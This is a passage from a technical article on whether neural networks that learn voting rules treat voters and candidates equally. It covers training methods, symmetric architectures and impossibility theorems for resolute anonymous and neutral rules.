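No voting rule that always elects a single winner can satisfy both anonymity and neutrality. The networks violated neutrality more than anonymity, and Hornischer and Terzopoulou also see this preference for anonymity as evidence of an inherent bias.

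These networks did not have to violate either anonymity or neutrality, because they can return ties, as can the rules they were copying. A perfect copy of Plurality would satisfy both axioms. The networks violated one axiom more than the other, but this difference does not show a trade-off between them. The comparison is even less informative for the word-embedding classifier, which was anonymous by design.

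A plausible explanation for the difference in the other two architectures is that errors in the weights of individual voters largely cancel out. The number of distinct relabellings can't explain it, since there are usually far more ways to rearrange the voters than to rearrange the alternatives, which makes anonymity the harder test.

Suppose that 10 of 40 voters put *a* first, and that a network has learned to add up first places, but with slightly wrong weights. If the weights of individual voters vary by about 10%, reassigning the same ballots among the voters typically changes the total for *a* by 0.28 of a vote, because its new supporters have different weights. If the network instead undervalues all support for *a* by 10%, the total is one vote too low. Errors of the same relative size therefore cause larger violations of neutrality than of anonymity. This simplifies what a trained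 network does, but it predicts the observed difference without assuming that networks are inherently biased toward one axiom.

### Where the bias comes from

An and Du suggest three reasons why a network can copy a rule's results without acquiring its axioms:

- **Sharp boundaries.** A voting rule's result stays the same over large regions of profiles and then changes abruptly, so a small error near a boundary changes the winner.
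- **Rare cases.** The unusual profiles that a test sample can miss may be missing from the training data too.
- **Separate examples.** An axiom relates the results on different profiles, while training corrects the network on one profile at a time.

The first reason fits the evidence well, since it predicts that errors cluster in close elections. The second, rarity, fits less well because anonymity and neutrality apply to every profile, and the violations turned up in a sample of only 400. Rarity better explains violations of axioms that concern specific paradoxes.

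The third reason is correct but incomplete. The training loss never compares the network's output on a profile with its output on a relabelled copy, so nothing directly penalises a difference. But a network that was right on every profile would still satisfy both axioms. Training on separate examples therefore explains why nothing forces the network's errors to be symmetric, but not why it makes errors. In a later experiment, adding relabelled copies to the training data worked no better than adding the same number of new elections.

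The networks failed on elections of the kind they had trained on, so a developer could not avoid the problem by using them only on familiar inputs. Hornischer and Terzopoulou drew the test profiles from the same distribution as the training profiles, and under impartial culture the relabelled copies are just as typical as the originals. An and Du also incorrectly write that the networks had low axiom satisfaction under distribution shift or in out-of-distribution tests, meaning on elections unlike those in training.

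The training data may have contributed to the bias, even under impartial culture. An election with three alternatives always used the names *a*, *b* and *c*, and one with seven used *a* to *g*. So *a* appeared in every training election and *g* in only one out of seven. Ignoring ties, *a* won about 37% of all training elections and *g* about 2%. The voters were numbered in the same way, so voter 1 cast a ballot in every election, but voter 77 did so in only about 39,000 out of 3 million. The empty places indicate how many alternatives there are, so a network could in principle correct for this imbalance, but it was trained on many more examples of some names than of others.

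*What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025), a study of committee elections, randomly renames the alternatives in every profile before computing the correct committee. It does this because some ways of generating profiles favour particular names. One of them produces only the ranking *a₁*, *a₂*, *a₃* and so on, which would teach a network always to elect the first names on the list.

This makes the ballots symmetric, but not the answers. The correct committee is the one that violates the fewest axioms, and if several are equally good, the procedure picks the first alphabetically. Because ties are broken after the renaming, the training data still favour early names. A network that copied these answers perfectly would violate neutrality for the same reason as the choir that broke ties alphabetically.

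### Larger networks and more data

The networks in this experiment had between 0.5 and 1.8 million parameters. Anil and Bao had earlier trained a perceptron with about 10 million parameters on about 61 million elections, twenty times as many as in this experiment, with up to 99 voters and 29 candidates. Rounded to the nearest percent, its accuracy was 100% for Plurality, 95% for Borda and 81% for Copeland. They also trained networks that treat the ballots as an unordered set, so the networks are anonymous by design. These networks reached 96 to 99% for Borda, but only 81 to 83% for Copeland.

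Anil and Bao's networks had to name a single winner, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of Hornischer and Terzopoulou. Anil and Bao's results do suggest that a simple perceptron can copy an easy rule almost perfectly if it is large enough and sees enough elections. As accuracy approaches 100% on a rule that satisfies both axioms, the violations must disappear too. But an accuracy of 99.5% also rounds to 100%, and if errors were independent at that rate, more than a fifth of seven-candidate profiles would still have an error in at least one of 50 relabelled copies.

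The architecture and the training objective can also narrow the gap. In a master's thesis, Pu (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to copy the same three rules. It was highly accurate and satisfied the axioms nearly as well as the rules do, especially anonymity. Because the training objective included the axioms, this result does not show what a transformer would learn from the examples alone.

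The experiment by Hornischer and Terzopoulou shows that a network can learn to match a rule's results on most elections without learning to treat all names alike. The experiment does not establish a limit on what current AI systems can do. For instance, a language model that can write code can implement Plurality as a short program that counts first places, instead of learning the rule from millions of elections. A tester can then check that program for anonymity and neutrality.

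## How a model can be made anonymous and neutral

A developer who wants a network to treat all voters alike and all alternatives alike can change the training data, the loss, the architecture, or the way the finished model runs. Adding relabelled training data or a penalty in the loss only makes violations rarer. A suitable architecture can rule them out, as can averaging over every relabelling when the model runs.

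### Relabelled copies in the training data

Developers can use data augmentation, which creates new training examples from existing ones. If a voting rule is neutral, renaming the alternatives on every ballot renames the winner in the same way, so one election with five alternatives and a known winner yields up to 120 training examples. If the rule is anonymous, developers can also reassign the ballots to different voters and keep the same winner.

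Hornischer and Terzopoulou tested training on relabelled elections with networks that were learning Plurality, Borda or Copeland, with up to 55 voters and five alternatives. In one version of the test, they trained a network on ordinary elections and then copied it. They trained one copy further on relabelled versions of the elections it had already seen, and the other on the same number of new elections. For the convolutional network and the word-embedding classifier, the copy trained on relabelled elections was almost always less neutral. The results for the perceptron were mixed.

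A network that sees only relabelled copies in the later stage might forget what it learned earlier, so in the other version they mixed new and relabelled elections in every batch and varied the proportions. When less than 10% of the elections were new, accuracy and neutrality were both poor. Above that, accuracy varied by at most five percentage points. As the share of new elections rose, neutrality either stayed about the same or was best when all the elections were new, with negligible exceptions.

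Augmentation reduced the need for new data. A batch of 20 new elections and 180 relabelled copies gave the perceptron and the word-embedding classifier nearly the same accuracy as a batch of 200 new elections. This helps when elections are scarce, as real ones are, or when the correct winner takes a lot of computation to find.

The disappointing result for neutrality makes sense under impartial culture, because new elections are already balanced across the alternatives' names and also contain new patterns of support, which relabelled copies lack. Augmentation should help more when the data are unbalanced, for example if the incumbent is always alternative *a*.

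*What Voting Rules Actually Do* applied the random renaming before the alphabetical tie-break, so the answers still favoured names early in the alphabet. Computing the winning committee first, and then renaming the ballots and the committee together, would remove this bias. The training data would then contain the same tied ballots with different answers, which the network could not fit perfectly.

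Qin, He and colleagues (2022) point out in *Benefits of Permutation-Equivariance in Auction Mechanisms* that neither a symmetric dataset nor data augmentation guarantees that a learned function will be equivariant.

### Penalties for depending on names

A penalty makes the training loss compare the network's outputs on a profile and on relabelled copies of it. The anonymity loss of Hornischer and Terzopoulou is

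L_A(f_w, P) = (1/N) Σᵣ KL( f_w(e(P)), f_w(e(πᵣ(P))) ),

where e encodes the profile, f_w is the network with weights w, and π₁, …, π_N are randomly drawn permutations of the voters. For each permutation, one runs the network on the original and on the reshuffled profile and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two outputs. The loss is the average of these N divergences. It is zero if the output is the same every time, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it.

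Suppose a network gives Antwerp a score of 0.6 on the choir's ballots and scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 on three reshuffled copies. If we treat the scores as probabilities, the divergences between the original score and the other three are 0, 0.020 and 0.023. Antwerp adds their average, about 0.014, to the loss.

A network that ignores the ballots also has an anonymity loss of zero, so the penalty needs to be combined with something that makes the ballots matter. This can be ordinary training on a known rule. In their third experiment, Hornischer and Terzopoulou instead used no known rule at all and trained networks only on losses derived from axioms:

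- The Condorcet loss is the divergence between the network's output and the ideal output, which is 1 for the Condorcet winner and 0 for everyone else. It is zero if there is no such winner.
- The Pareto loss adds up the scores of alternatives that every voter ranks below some particular rival.
- The independence loss concerns pairs of alternatives. It reshuffles every ballot while keeping the order of the two, and penalises any change in their scores. The axiom behind it says that a loser must not become a winner if no voter changes their mind about how it compares with a current winner.
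- The "no winner" loss is max(0.5 − s, 0), where s is the highest score. It is positive only when every alternative falls short of the winning threshold.

The training objective was the sum of the chosen losses, averaged over random profiles. The perceptron and the convolutional network trained on all four of these losses and the anonymity loss. Their satisfaction degrees for anonymity under impartial culture were 77.8% and 85.2%, so the penalty doesn't guarantee the axiom. It is hard to tell how much the penalty helped, because the paper compares different sets of losses only for the word-embedding classifier, which is anonymous with or without it.

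Some violations remain partly because a small shift in the scores can change the winner while barely increasing the loss. An and Du warn more generally that soft constraints of this kind can fail unnoticed.

Penalties also slow training, because every sampled permutation requires another run of the network. On a laptop, the perceptron took about five and a half hours to train and the convolutional network about six. The word-embedding classifier, which needed neither the anonymity loss nor the independence loss, took two hours.

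Pu (2025), in *Voting Theory and Machine Learning*, also used an axiom-based loss to train the transformer mentioned earlier. One module of the transformer encodes the voters' preferences, and another computes the collective decision. With this loss alone, the network only approximates anonymity.

### Anonymity from adding up the ballots

A network is exactly anonymous if it processes every ballot in the same way and then adds up the results. Let v turn one ballot into a list of numbers, and let g turn the total into scores for the alternatives, so that F(P) = g(v(P₁) + … + v(Pₙ)). For any permutation π of the voters,

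F(π(P)) = g(v(P_π(1)) + … + v(P_π(n)))
= g(v(P₁) + … + v(Pₙ)) = F(P),

because both sums have the same terms. This holds for all weights, so training cannot break it.

Adding up the ballots can preserve all the information that an anonymous rule could use. If v turns each possible ranking into a list with a 1 in that ranking's own position and 0 everywhere else, the choir's ballots add up to a list with 3, 2, 1 and 1 in four positions and 0 elsewhere, which gives the number of voters who submitted each ranking. Averaging, which the word-embedding classifier uses, is also exactly anonymous, but it can lose the size of the electorate. A network that receives only the average must return the same result if every ballot appears twice. Plurality, Borda and Copeland have this property, but a rule with a minimum turnout does not.

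(Computers round when they add, and the rounding can depend on the order of the terms. Two reshuffled profiles may therefore get scores that differ in the last digits, which matters only if a score is almost exactly at the threshold.)

Sorting the ballots alphabetically before the network sees them would also make any architecture anonymous, even a plain perceptron, but a small change to one ballot can then move many others to different inputs. Hornischer and Terzopoulou sorted the ballots differently, starting with voter 1's ballot and arranging the others by similarity, so the order still depended on who voter 1 was.

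### Deep Sets, Set Transformers and graph networks

Machine-learning researchers have developed several architectures for inputs without a meaningful order. Anil and Bao compared three of them on voting.

**Deep Sets** is the construction just described, with a small network as v and another as g. The word-embedding classifier is a simple version in which v looks up each ranking in a table. The ballots influence one another only through the total.

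**Set Transformers** let the ballots interact before they are pooled. Each ballot starts as a list of numbers, and an attention layer replaces each list with a weighted mixture of all the lists. The weights depend on the ballots' contents, not their positions, so reordering the ballots only reorders the lists. A final pooling step then removes the order.

**Graph networks** treat each ballot as a node connected to every other node. In each layer, a node combines its own numbers with a sum over its neighbours, which does not depend on their order. Pooling all the nodes at the end makes the result anonymous.

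Building anonymity into these networks does not limit which anonymous rules they can approximate. Earlier researchers had proved that Deep Sets and Set Transformers can approximate any function that ignores the order of its inputs, and Anil and Bao proved the same for their graph network. Every anonymous voting rule is such a function if we set ties aside. The theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

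Here is how often each network named the right winner in elections with up to 99 voters and 29 candidates (10 for Kemeny):

| Network | Borda | Copeland | Minimax | Kemeny |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set Transformer | 99% | 82% | 80% | 94% |
| Graph network | 99% | 81% | 77% | 82% |
| Deep Sets | 96% | 83% | 78% | 89% |
| Perceptron | 95% | 81% | 75% | 76% |

The Kemeny rule finds the ranking that agrees with as many of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible, and elects the alternative at the top. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so a fast approximation would be useful. The anonymous networks have their clearest advantage on this rule, and they trained on only a third as many elections as the perceptron. All four networks were at least 96% accurate on three real datasets, including one of people's preferences among types of sushi.

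The anonymous networks can also handle larger electorates than those they were trained on. On Borda elections with 150 to 199 voters, the Set Transformer was still 99% accurate, the graph network 98% and Deep Sets 95%. The perceptron has a fixed number of inputs, so it could not process these elections.

None of this makes a model neutral. An and Du describe networks for sets as matching both anonymity and neutrality, but the set in these networks consists of voters. Candidates still have numbered positions inside every ballot, and there cannot be more of them than the maximum used in training.

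### Building in neutrality as well

*Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* gets both axioms from the architecture by making the candidates nodes too. The choir's election becomes a graph with seven voter nodes and three city nodes. Each voter is connected to each city, and a number on the connection shows how much the voter likes that city. A node's label shows only whether it is a voter or a candidate, so the network never receives a name.

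For rankings, the number on the connection is 1 − r/m, where r is the city's place on the ballot and m is the number of cities. With three cities, a first place is worth 2/3, a second place 1/3 and a last place 0. If each city node adds up the numbers on its connections, Antwerp gets 7/3, Bologna 8/3 and Cork 6/3, which are the Borda scores divided by three. Further layers pass information back and forth between voters and cities, so the network can compute more complicated rules.

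Every layer applies the same function to all nodes, so permuting the nodes permutes their final scores in the same way. The network then keeps only the candidates' scores. Permuting the voters leaves these scores unchanged, which makes the network anonymous, and permuting the candidates permutes the scores to match, which makes it neutral.

The network has the same number of parameters for an election of any size, so it can be used with more candidates than it was trained on. The researchers trained it with at most 50 voters and 10 candidates and tested it with 100 voters and 20 candidates. It found the Borda winner every time, the Plurality winner in 92% of elections, and the Copeland winner in 78%. Its accuracy was only 49% for the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, so a perfectly anonymous and neutral network can still copy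 a rule badly.

Deep Sets did much worse than the graph network in this study. With 75 voters and 10 candidates, its best results were 83% for Plurality and 46% for Borda, while the graph network scored 99% and 100% with 75 voters and 15 candidates. The paper suggests that the graph network does better because it doesn't have to use any capacity to learn neutrality. That is plausible, but some of the gap probably comes from size and training, since Anil and Bao's version of Deep Sets, with at least ten times as many parameters, reached 96% on Borda.

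### Averaging over relabellings at run time

A developer can also make a finished network neutral without changing its weights. For each permutation σ of the alternatives, one renames them on every ballot, runs the network, and moves the scores back to their original names. The final score is the average over all m! permutations:

F̄(P) = (1/m!) Σ_σ σ⁻¹ f(σ(P)).

To see that this is neutral, take any permutation τ and write ρ for στ, so that σ⁻¹ = τρ⁻¹. Then

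F̄(τ(P)) = (1/m!) Σ_σ σ⁻¹ f(στ(P))
= τ (1/m!) Σ_ρ ρ⁻¹ f(ρ(P)) = τ(F̄(P)).

The second line holds because ρ runs through all the permutations as σ does. Applying the same winning threshold to every alternative preserves the symmetry. Qin and colleagues state the general result, which also covers other kinds of symmetry, and add that averaging doesn't change a function that is already equivariant.

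For example, suppose a network scores *a* at 0.55 and *b* at 0.48 on some ballots. When the two names are swapped, it scores *a* at 0.60 and *b* at 0.41. So *a* wins both times, which violates neutrality. Undoing the swap in the second run turns its scores into 0.41 for *a* and 0.60 for *b*. Averaging the two runs then gives 0.48 for *a* and 0.54 for *b*, so *b* wins. Starting from the swapped ballots, the same procedure gives 0.54 for *a* and 0.48 for *b*, so *a* wins and the winner changes with the names, as neutrality requires.

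Averaging removes the bias but cannot add information that is missing from the network's scores. If a network always gives *a* a score of 1 and *b* a score of 0, both averages are 0.5, so neither wins when the threshold is "above 0.5".

In their third experiment, Hornischer and Terzopoulou made the word-embedding classifier anonymous through its architecture and neutral by averaging over at most 120 permutations. They had trained it only on the "no winner", Condorcet and Pareto losses. The table gives satisfaction degrees in percent under impartial culture. Stable Voting, a rule that Holliday and Pacuit published in 2023, had the highest mean of the 16 known rules compared.

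| | Anonymity | Neutrality | Condorcet | Pareto | Independence | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word-embedding classifier, plain | 100 | 72.5 | 94.2 | 100 | 41.8 | 81.7 |
| Word-embedding classifier, averaged | 100 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | 41.2 | 87.6 |
| Perceptron, plain | 77.8 | 75.8 | 92.5 | 100 | 39.5 | 77.1 |
| Perceptron, averaged over all renamings | 89.2 | 100 | 95.0 | 100 | 42.2 | 85.3 |
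| Perceptron, averaged over a sample of both kinds | 89.8 | 86.8 | 95.5 | 100 | 36.5 | 81.7 |
| Stable Voting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 43.0 | 88.6 |

Averaging raised the classifier's mean by 5.9 points, of which 5.5 came from neutrality, so it did little harm to the other axioms. The classifier still trailed Stable Voting, but the order reversed over five repetitions of the test, in which it scored 88.5% and Stable Voting 88.1%. The averaged classifier was also ahead on Euclidean profiles, but behind on Mallows and urn profiles. No rule can score 100% on every axiom, because Arrow's theorem rules out satisfying anonymity, Pareto and independence together. The classifier disagreed with the closest known rule in 9% of elections, so it had not simply rediscovered one.

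### Why a sample is not enough

Averaging over every ordering of the alternatives takes 120 runs per election with five alternatives and about 3.6 million with ten. Averaging over every ordering of 55 voters is impossible. For the perceptron and the convolutional network, whose design does not guarantee anonymity, Hornischer and Terzopoulou therefore drew 12 random permutations of the alternatives and, for each one, 10 random permutations of the voters.

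The proof fails for a sample S because the relabelled profile τ(P) is averaged over the permutations στ with σ in S, and these are generally not the permutations in S. The original and relabelled profiles are thus averaged over different samples. Suppose that the full average for some alternative is 0.52, just enough to win, and that single runs vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. An average of 12 random runs then falls below 0.5 about a quarter of the time. With 120 runs, this still happens about 1% of the time.

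The table shows that the perceptron's neutrality rose from 75.8% to 86.8% with the sampled average, and to 100% with the full average over names. Both methods used up to 120 runs. The full average never reorders the voters, but it raised the perceptron's anonymity almost as much as the sampled average did. It raised the convolutional network's anonymity more, to 92.2% compared with 86.0%, probably because averaging many runs smooths out errors of all kinds. With a budget of 120 runs, it was therefore better to average fully for one axiom than to sample for both.

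Some smaller sets of permutations give an exact but weaker guarantee. Rotating five names through five positions takes only five runs, and every name occupies every position once. The average is equivariant under rotations, because one rotation followed by another is also a rotation. Swapping just two names may still change it. Developers use similar shortcuts when they reorder the options in a language model's prompt.

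Another shortcut is to rename the alternatives in an order that depends only on the ballots, such as from highest to lowest Borda score. One run is then enough unless some alternatives tie, in which case the developer has to average over their possible orders. However, the model's scores can jump when a single ballot changes the Borda order.

### Evidence from auctions

Researchers have studied these methods in more detail for auctions, where the loss from unequal treatment can be measured. A learned auction takes each bidder's bid for each item and returns who gets what and how much each bidder pays. The bidders correspond to voters, but they also appear in the outcome, so the network should be equivariant under permutations of both bidders and items.

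Rahme, Jelassi and colleagues (2020), in *A Permutation-Equivariant Neural Network Architecture For Auction Design*, measured how much the revenue of RegretNet, a standard auction network without built-in symmetry, depends on how bidders and items are labelled. For each set of bids, they tried every ordering of the bidders and items and recorded the difference between the highest and lowest revenue. With one bidder and two items, the difference was close to zero after training on 500,000 samples, but not after 5,000. With four bidders and five items, it was mostly between 3.8% and 15% of the estimated optimal revenue, even with 500,000 samples. If six bidders coordinated to choose the worst order for the seller, revenue would fall by more than 8%. The researchers consider such collusion unlikely and see the real problem as unfairness, because the network treats two bidders with the same bids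 differently.

Their alternative, EquivariantNet, uses layers that apply the same weights to every bidder and every item. Each layer updates each entry in the table of bids using the entry's own value and the averages over its row, its column and the whole table. Trained on only 20 samples, both networks fitted the training data, but only EquivariantNet also did well on new bids. A network trained with one bidder and five items also worked with two to ten items. Changing the number of bidders worked less well.

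The symmetry need not reduce the seller's revenue. If all bidders come from the same population and the items are interchangeable in advance, at least one optimal auction is equivariant. Rahme and colleagues note that in some real auctions these conditions hold only within groups of bidders or items, and their architecture does not allow for that.

Qin and colleagues compared averaging a finished auction network with building the average into training. They measured revenue and regret, which is the most a bidder could gain by lying about what an item is worth to them. They proved that when the distribution of valuations is symmetric, averaging leaves expected revenue unchanged and cannot increase expected regret. With five bidders and one item, averaging a finished RegretNet left revenue at 0.658 and cut regret from 0.000159 to 0.000065. A network that used the average throughout training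 had higher revenue than the averaged RegretNet, at 0.677, but also more regret, at 0.000132. Its revenue was above the theoretical optimum of 0.672, which assumes that bidders gain nothing by lying. Hornischer and Terzopoulou averaged only after training, so their voting networks might also improve if the average were part of training.

More recent auction networks use attention to get the same symmetry. An and Du describe a 2025 transformer for joint auctions and a 2026 network for selling computing resources. Both keep bidders anonymous even when the number of bidders varies.

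### What remains uncertified

If a network relies on augmentation or penalties to make it anonymous and neutral, its developer can report test results but has no proof that it has either property. Certifying such networks is still an open problem. The right architecture provides both properties without any analysis of the trained weights.

Even then, the proof covers only the steps it describes. The graph network for elections returns a probability for each candidate, and the paper suggests picking the most probable one if a single winner is needed. If two candidates tie for the highest probability, typical software picks the one listed first, and the system is no longer neutral. Programming errors, such as mishandling empty places on a ballot, can also break a symmetry that has been proved. A relabelling test is still worth running on a network that is symmetric by design, because any violation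 beyond rounding error points to a tie-break or a bug.

Other axioms need separate guarantees. The graph network satisfies the Condorcet principle if its winners are restricted to the Smith set, the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside it head to head. For monotonicity, the requirement that more support never hurt a candidate, Anil and Bao offer a penalty rather than a guarantee. They caution that their networks lack worst-case guarantees and transparency, and advise against using them directly in sensitive settings until researchers have addressed both problems.

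## Why a rule that always picks one winner may be unable to pass both tests

A voting rule is resolute if it always returns exactly one winner. Many systems have to be resolute because there is only one job to fill or one answer to show. For some numbers of voters and alternatives, no resolute rule satisfies both anonymity and neutrality, so training cannot produce one.

### Two short proofs

Suppose voter 1 ranks *a* above *b* and voter 2 ranks *b* above *a*. As in the proof of May's theorem, swapping the names *a* and *b* has the same effect as swapping the two voters' ballots, so neutrality requires the winner to change and anonymity requires it to stay the same. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) gives this two-voter proof.

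The two tests can conflict even without an even split. Suppose that three voters submit the rankings *abc*, *bca* and *cab*. Rename *a* as *b*, *b* as *c*, and *c* as *a*. The first ballot becomes *bca*, the second *cab* and the third *abc*, so the three rankings are the same but each now belongs to a different voter. If *a* won before, neutrality requires *b* to win now, but anonymity requires *a* to win again. The same conflict arises if *b* or *c* won before. Head-to-head contests don't settle the winner, because *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, each by two votes to one.

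Both proofs use a symmetry of the profile, which is a relabelling of the alternatives that leaves the number of voters with each ranking unchanged. If a symmetry moves an alternative, a rule that satisfies both axioms cannot elect that alternative alone. Xia calls an alternative that no symmetry moves a fixed-point decision. A profile with no fixed-point decisions is a problem profile, and every resolute rule violates at least one of the axioms there.

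On all other profiles, a single resolute rule can satisfy both axioms. To build one, we sort the profiles into families whose members differ only by relabelling. In each family, we choose one profile, elect one of its fixed alternatives, and relabel that winner to get the winner for each other member. The results never conflict, because two relabellings that take the chosen profile to the same profile differ only by a symmetry of the chosen profile, which does not move the winner.

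### Moulin's two conditions

Researchers often state the impossibility without conditions, as in the introductions to Xia (2020), *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, and Xia (2024), *Computing Most Equitable Voting Rules*. That statement is correct for a rule that has to handle elections of every size, but wrong for many particular sizes. For example, majority rule is resolute, anonymous and neutral when there are two alternatives and an odd number of voters, none of them indifferent.

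Moulin worked out the exact conditions in 1983 for n voters who each rank all m alternatives. According to Xia, there are two results:

- A resolute rule that is anonymous and neutral exists if and only if m is not a sum of divisors of n greater than 1. The sum may have a single term or repeat a divisor.
- A resolute rule that is anonymous, neutral and Pareto efficient exists if and only if n and m! have no common factor greater than 1. Equivalently, m is smaller than every divisor of n greater than 1.

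Suppose six voters rank five alternatives. The number 5 is the sum of 2 and 3, which both divide 6. Let σ swap *a* with *b* and rotate *c*, *d* and *e*. Applying σ repeatedly to the ranking *abcde* produces six different rankings before the first one returns. If each voter submits a different one of the six, σ is a symmetry of the profile that moves every alternative, so this is a problem profile.

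Conversely, suppose that a problem profile has s symmetries, counting the one that changes nothing. Put two alternatives in the same group if some symmetry turns one into the other. Every group then has at least two members. Every symmetry except the one that changes nothing alters every complete ranking, so the rankings fall into batches of s, and within a batch each ranking was submitted by the same number of voters. Therefore s divides n. By a standard theorem about permutations, the size of each group divides s, and therefore n. The group sizes add up to m, so m is a sum of divisors of n greater than 1.

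The two conditions are easy to confuse. Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, attributes the second one to Moulin but leaves out Pareto efficiency. Some examples show the difference:

| Voters | Alternatives | Anonymous and neutral | Also Pareto efficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | impossible | impossible |
| 3 | 2 | possible | possible |
| 3 | 3 | impossible | impossible |
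| 4 | 3 | possible | impossible |
| 6 | 5 | impossible | impossible |
| 7 | 3 | possible | possible |
| 55 | 4 | possible | possible |
| 55 | 5 | impossible | impossible |

In the fourth row, the only divisors of 4 greater than 1 are 2 and 4, and 3 is not a sum of these, so a resolute rule can pass both tests. But suppose that two voters submit *abc* and two submit *bac*. Swapping *a* and *b* leaves the same set of ballots, so a rule that passes both tests can't elect either of them. It has to elect *c*, which all four voters rank last.

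The conditions change if voters do not have to rank every candidate. In New York City's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary, voters could rank up to five of 13 candidates. Suppose every voter lists only one, and the candidates are split into a group of seven and a group of six. Any large enough number of voters can be written as 7x + 6y, so each candidate in the first group can get x votes and each in the second group y votes. Rotating the candidates within each group then moves every candidate but leaves the vote counts unchanged. Xia proves that with such ballots and 13 candidates, the clash occurs for every electorate of at least 85 voters.

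Approval ballots let voters mark every candidate they accept, so all voters might accept all candidates. Swapping the candidates' names then changes no ballot, so neutrality alone rules out choosing one committee over another. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) states that a rule for electing committees from such ballots can be resolute (always choosing exactly one committee) or neutral, but not both. This does not carry over to elections in which voters rank all the candidates.

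### Ways out

The simplest solution is to allow ties, as Plurality, Borda and Copeland do. To keep ties rare, one can require a single winner whenever, roughly, no two head-to-head margins are equal. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) calls this quasi-resoluteness. Minimax is one of several rules that combine it with anonymity and neutrality. The paper also proves that, with up to four candidates, no such rule satisfies an axiom against spoilers, which requires that a candidate who wins in some field and beats a newcomer head to head still wins when the newcomer joins.

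A rule that must pick a single winner needs a way to break ties. *Regret-free truth-telling voting rules* (2022) describes the two classical choices. Using a fixed order of the alternatives, such as alphabetical order, preserves anonymity but violates neutrality, while following one fixed voter's ranking does the reverse.

These tie-breaks cause more violations than necessary, because many ties are not problem profiles. Suppose two voters submit *abc* and *cba*. Borda gives all three alternatives 2 points. Swapping *a* and *c* only exchanges the two ballots, so a rule that satisfies both axioms cannot elect either one. No symmetry moves *b*, so electing *b*, the compromise, satisfies both axioms. Alphabetical tie-breaking would elect *a* and violate neutrality.

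Xia calls a resolute rule most equitable if it satisfies both axioms on every profile where that is possible. When such a rule breaks the ties of a known rule, its choice is limited to the tied winners. Xia proved that a most equitable version of every anonymous and neutral rule exists, and found a method to compute it:

1. Rename the alternatives so that the ballots come first in a fixed ordering of all possible collections of ballots. In this ordering, having more *abc* ballots counts first.
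2. Among the tied winners that no symmetry moves, choose the one whose new name comes first in the alphabet.
3. Translate the choice back to the original names.

The original names don't affect the result, because step 1 turns all relabelled copies of a profile into the same collection of ballots. If one ranking is more common than any other, step 1 turns it into *abc*, so the method picks the eligible winner that this ranking places highest. In the choir's election, all three cities tied under Copeland. The most common ranking, with three ballots, was Antwerp, Bologna, Cork, so Antwerp wins without violating anonymity or neutrality.

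For complete rankings, this takes polynomial time, since step 1 only has to try renamings that turn one of the most common rankings into *abc*. For other ballots, Xia gives a somewhat slower method. It also returns a flag showing whether any resolute rule could satisfy both axioms on the profile. For many kinds of ballots, computing this flag is as hard as deciding whether two networks are identical except for the names of their nodes. On a problem profile, even a most equitable rule needs an arbitrary tie-break.

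A fair random draw is a better tie-break if the axioms apply to the probabilities of winning, as they do for random systems. On the cycle *abc*, *bca*, *cab*, each alternative wins with probability 1/3, and no relabelling changes this. The randomness must come from outside the ballots, because if software computes its seed from them, the same ballots always produce the same winner and the impossibility applies again.

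### Equal roles without full anonymity

Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues (2018), in *Equitable Voting Rules*, weaken anonymity instead. They call a rule equitable if, for any two voters v and w, some permutation of the voters moves v into w's place and never changes a result. Full anonymity requires that no permutation of the voters ever change a result.

Their main example has nine voters, numbered in order across three counties of three. Each county chooses by majority, and the candidate who wins the most counties wins the election. If voters 1 to 5 choose *A* and the others choose *B*, *A* wins two counties and the election. If voters 5 and 9 then trade ballots, *B* wins two counties and the election. The rule is therefore not anonymous, but no voter has a special role, because swapping whole counties, or voters within a county, never changes the result.

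For some electorates, a neutral rule that always picks one winner can meet this weaker condition even though it cannot be anonymous. In one example with six voters, one sits at the centre of a circle and the other five, numbered 1 to 5, sit around it. The majority wins unless the vote splits three to three. In a tie, the centre voter's side wins if its other two members are neighbours on the circle, and otherwise the other side wins.

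This rule never ties and does not depend on the names of the two alternatives, so it is resolute and neutral. It is also equitable, although the centre voter seems to have a special position. The result never changes when the centre voter trades ballots with voter 1 while voter 3 trades with voter 4, or when the circle is rotated. Together these moves can put any voter in any place. But 20 of the 64 profiles split three to three, and the rule fails the ordinary anonymity test on all of them, so it scores 69%.

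With two voters, the weaker condition does not help, because the only way to move voter 1 into voter 2's place is to swap them. Bartholdi and colleagues cite a 1960 result by Isbell that equitable, neutral and resolute rules exist for some even numbers of voters but not for others.

Giving voters equal roles can also leave small groups with a lot of power. For any number of voters n, some equitable and neutral rule lets some group of about 2√n voters decide the outcome by agreeing. With 100 voters, a group of 19 can be enough. No equitable rule lets fewer than √n voters do this.

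### What the ballots leave undecided

Feys treats tie-breaking in general, including in chess tournaments and football leagues. The input consists of the standings, which may contain ties, and any other data the rule may use, such as match results or ballots. If a symmetry of this input turns one contestant into another, no deterministic rule can rank the two strictly and still treat contestants equally. (Feys calls equal treatment of contestants "anonymity", but in an election the contestants are the alternatives, so this is neutrality.)

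The symmetries sort the contestants into groups whose members the data cannot distinguish. Feys proves that any strict ranking that keeps each group together consists of this grouping plus an arbitrary ordering of tied groups and of the members within each group. A rule can avoid making an arbitrary decision based on names only by leaving ties, using chance, or bringing in outside data.

This impossibility depends on at least one possible input being symmetric, although Feys presents it as unconditional, in contrast to Moulin's arithmetic. For a fixed number of voters, that arithmetic determines whether a symmetric input exists. The theorem also concerns complete rankings rather than single winners. On the profile with two *abc* and two *bac* ballots, a neutral rule can elect *c* but cannot rank either *a* or *b* above the other.

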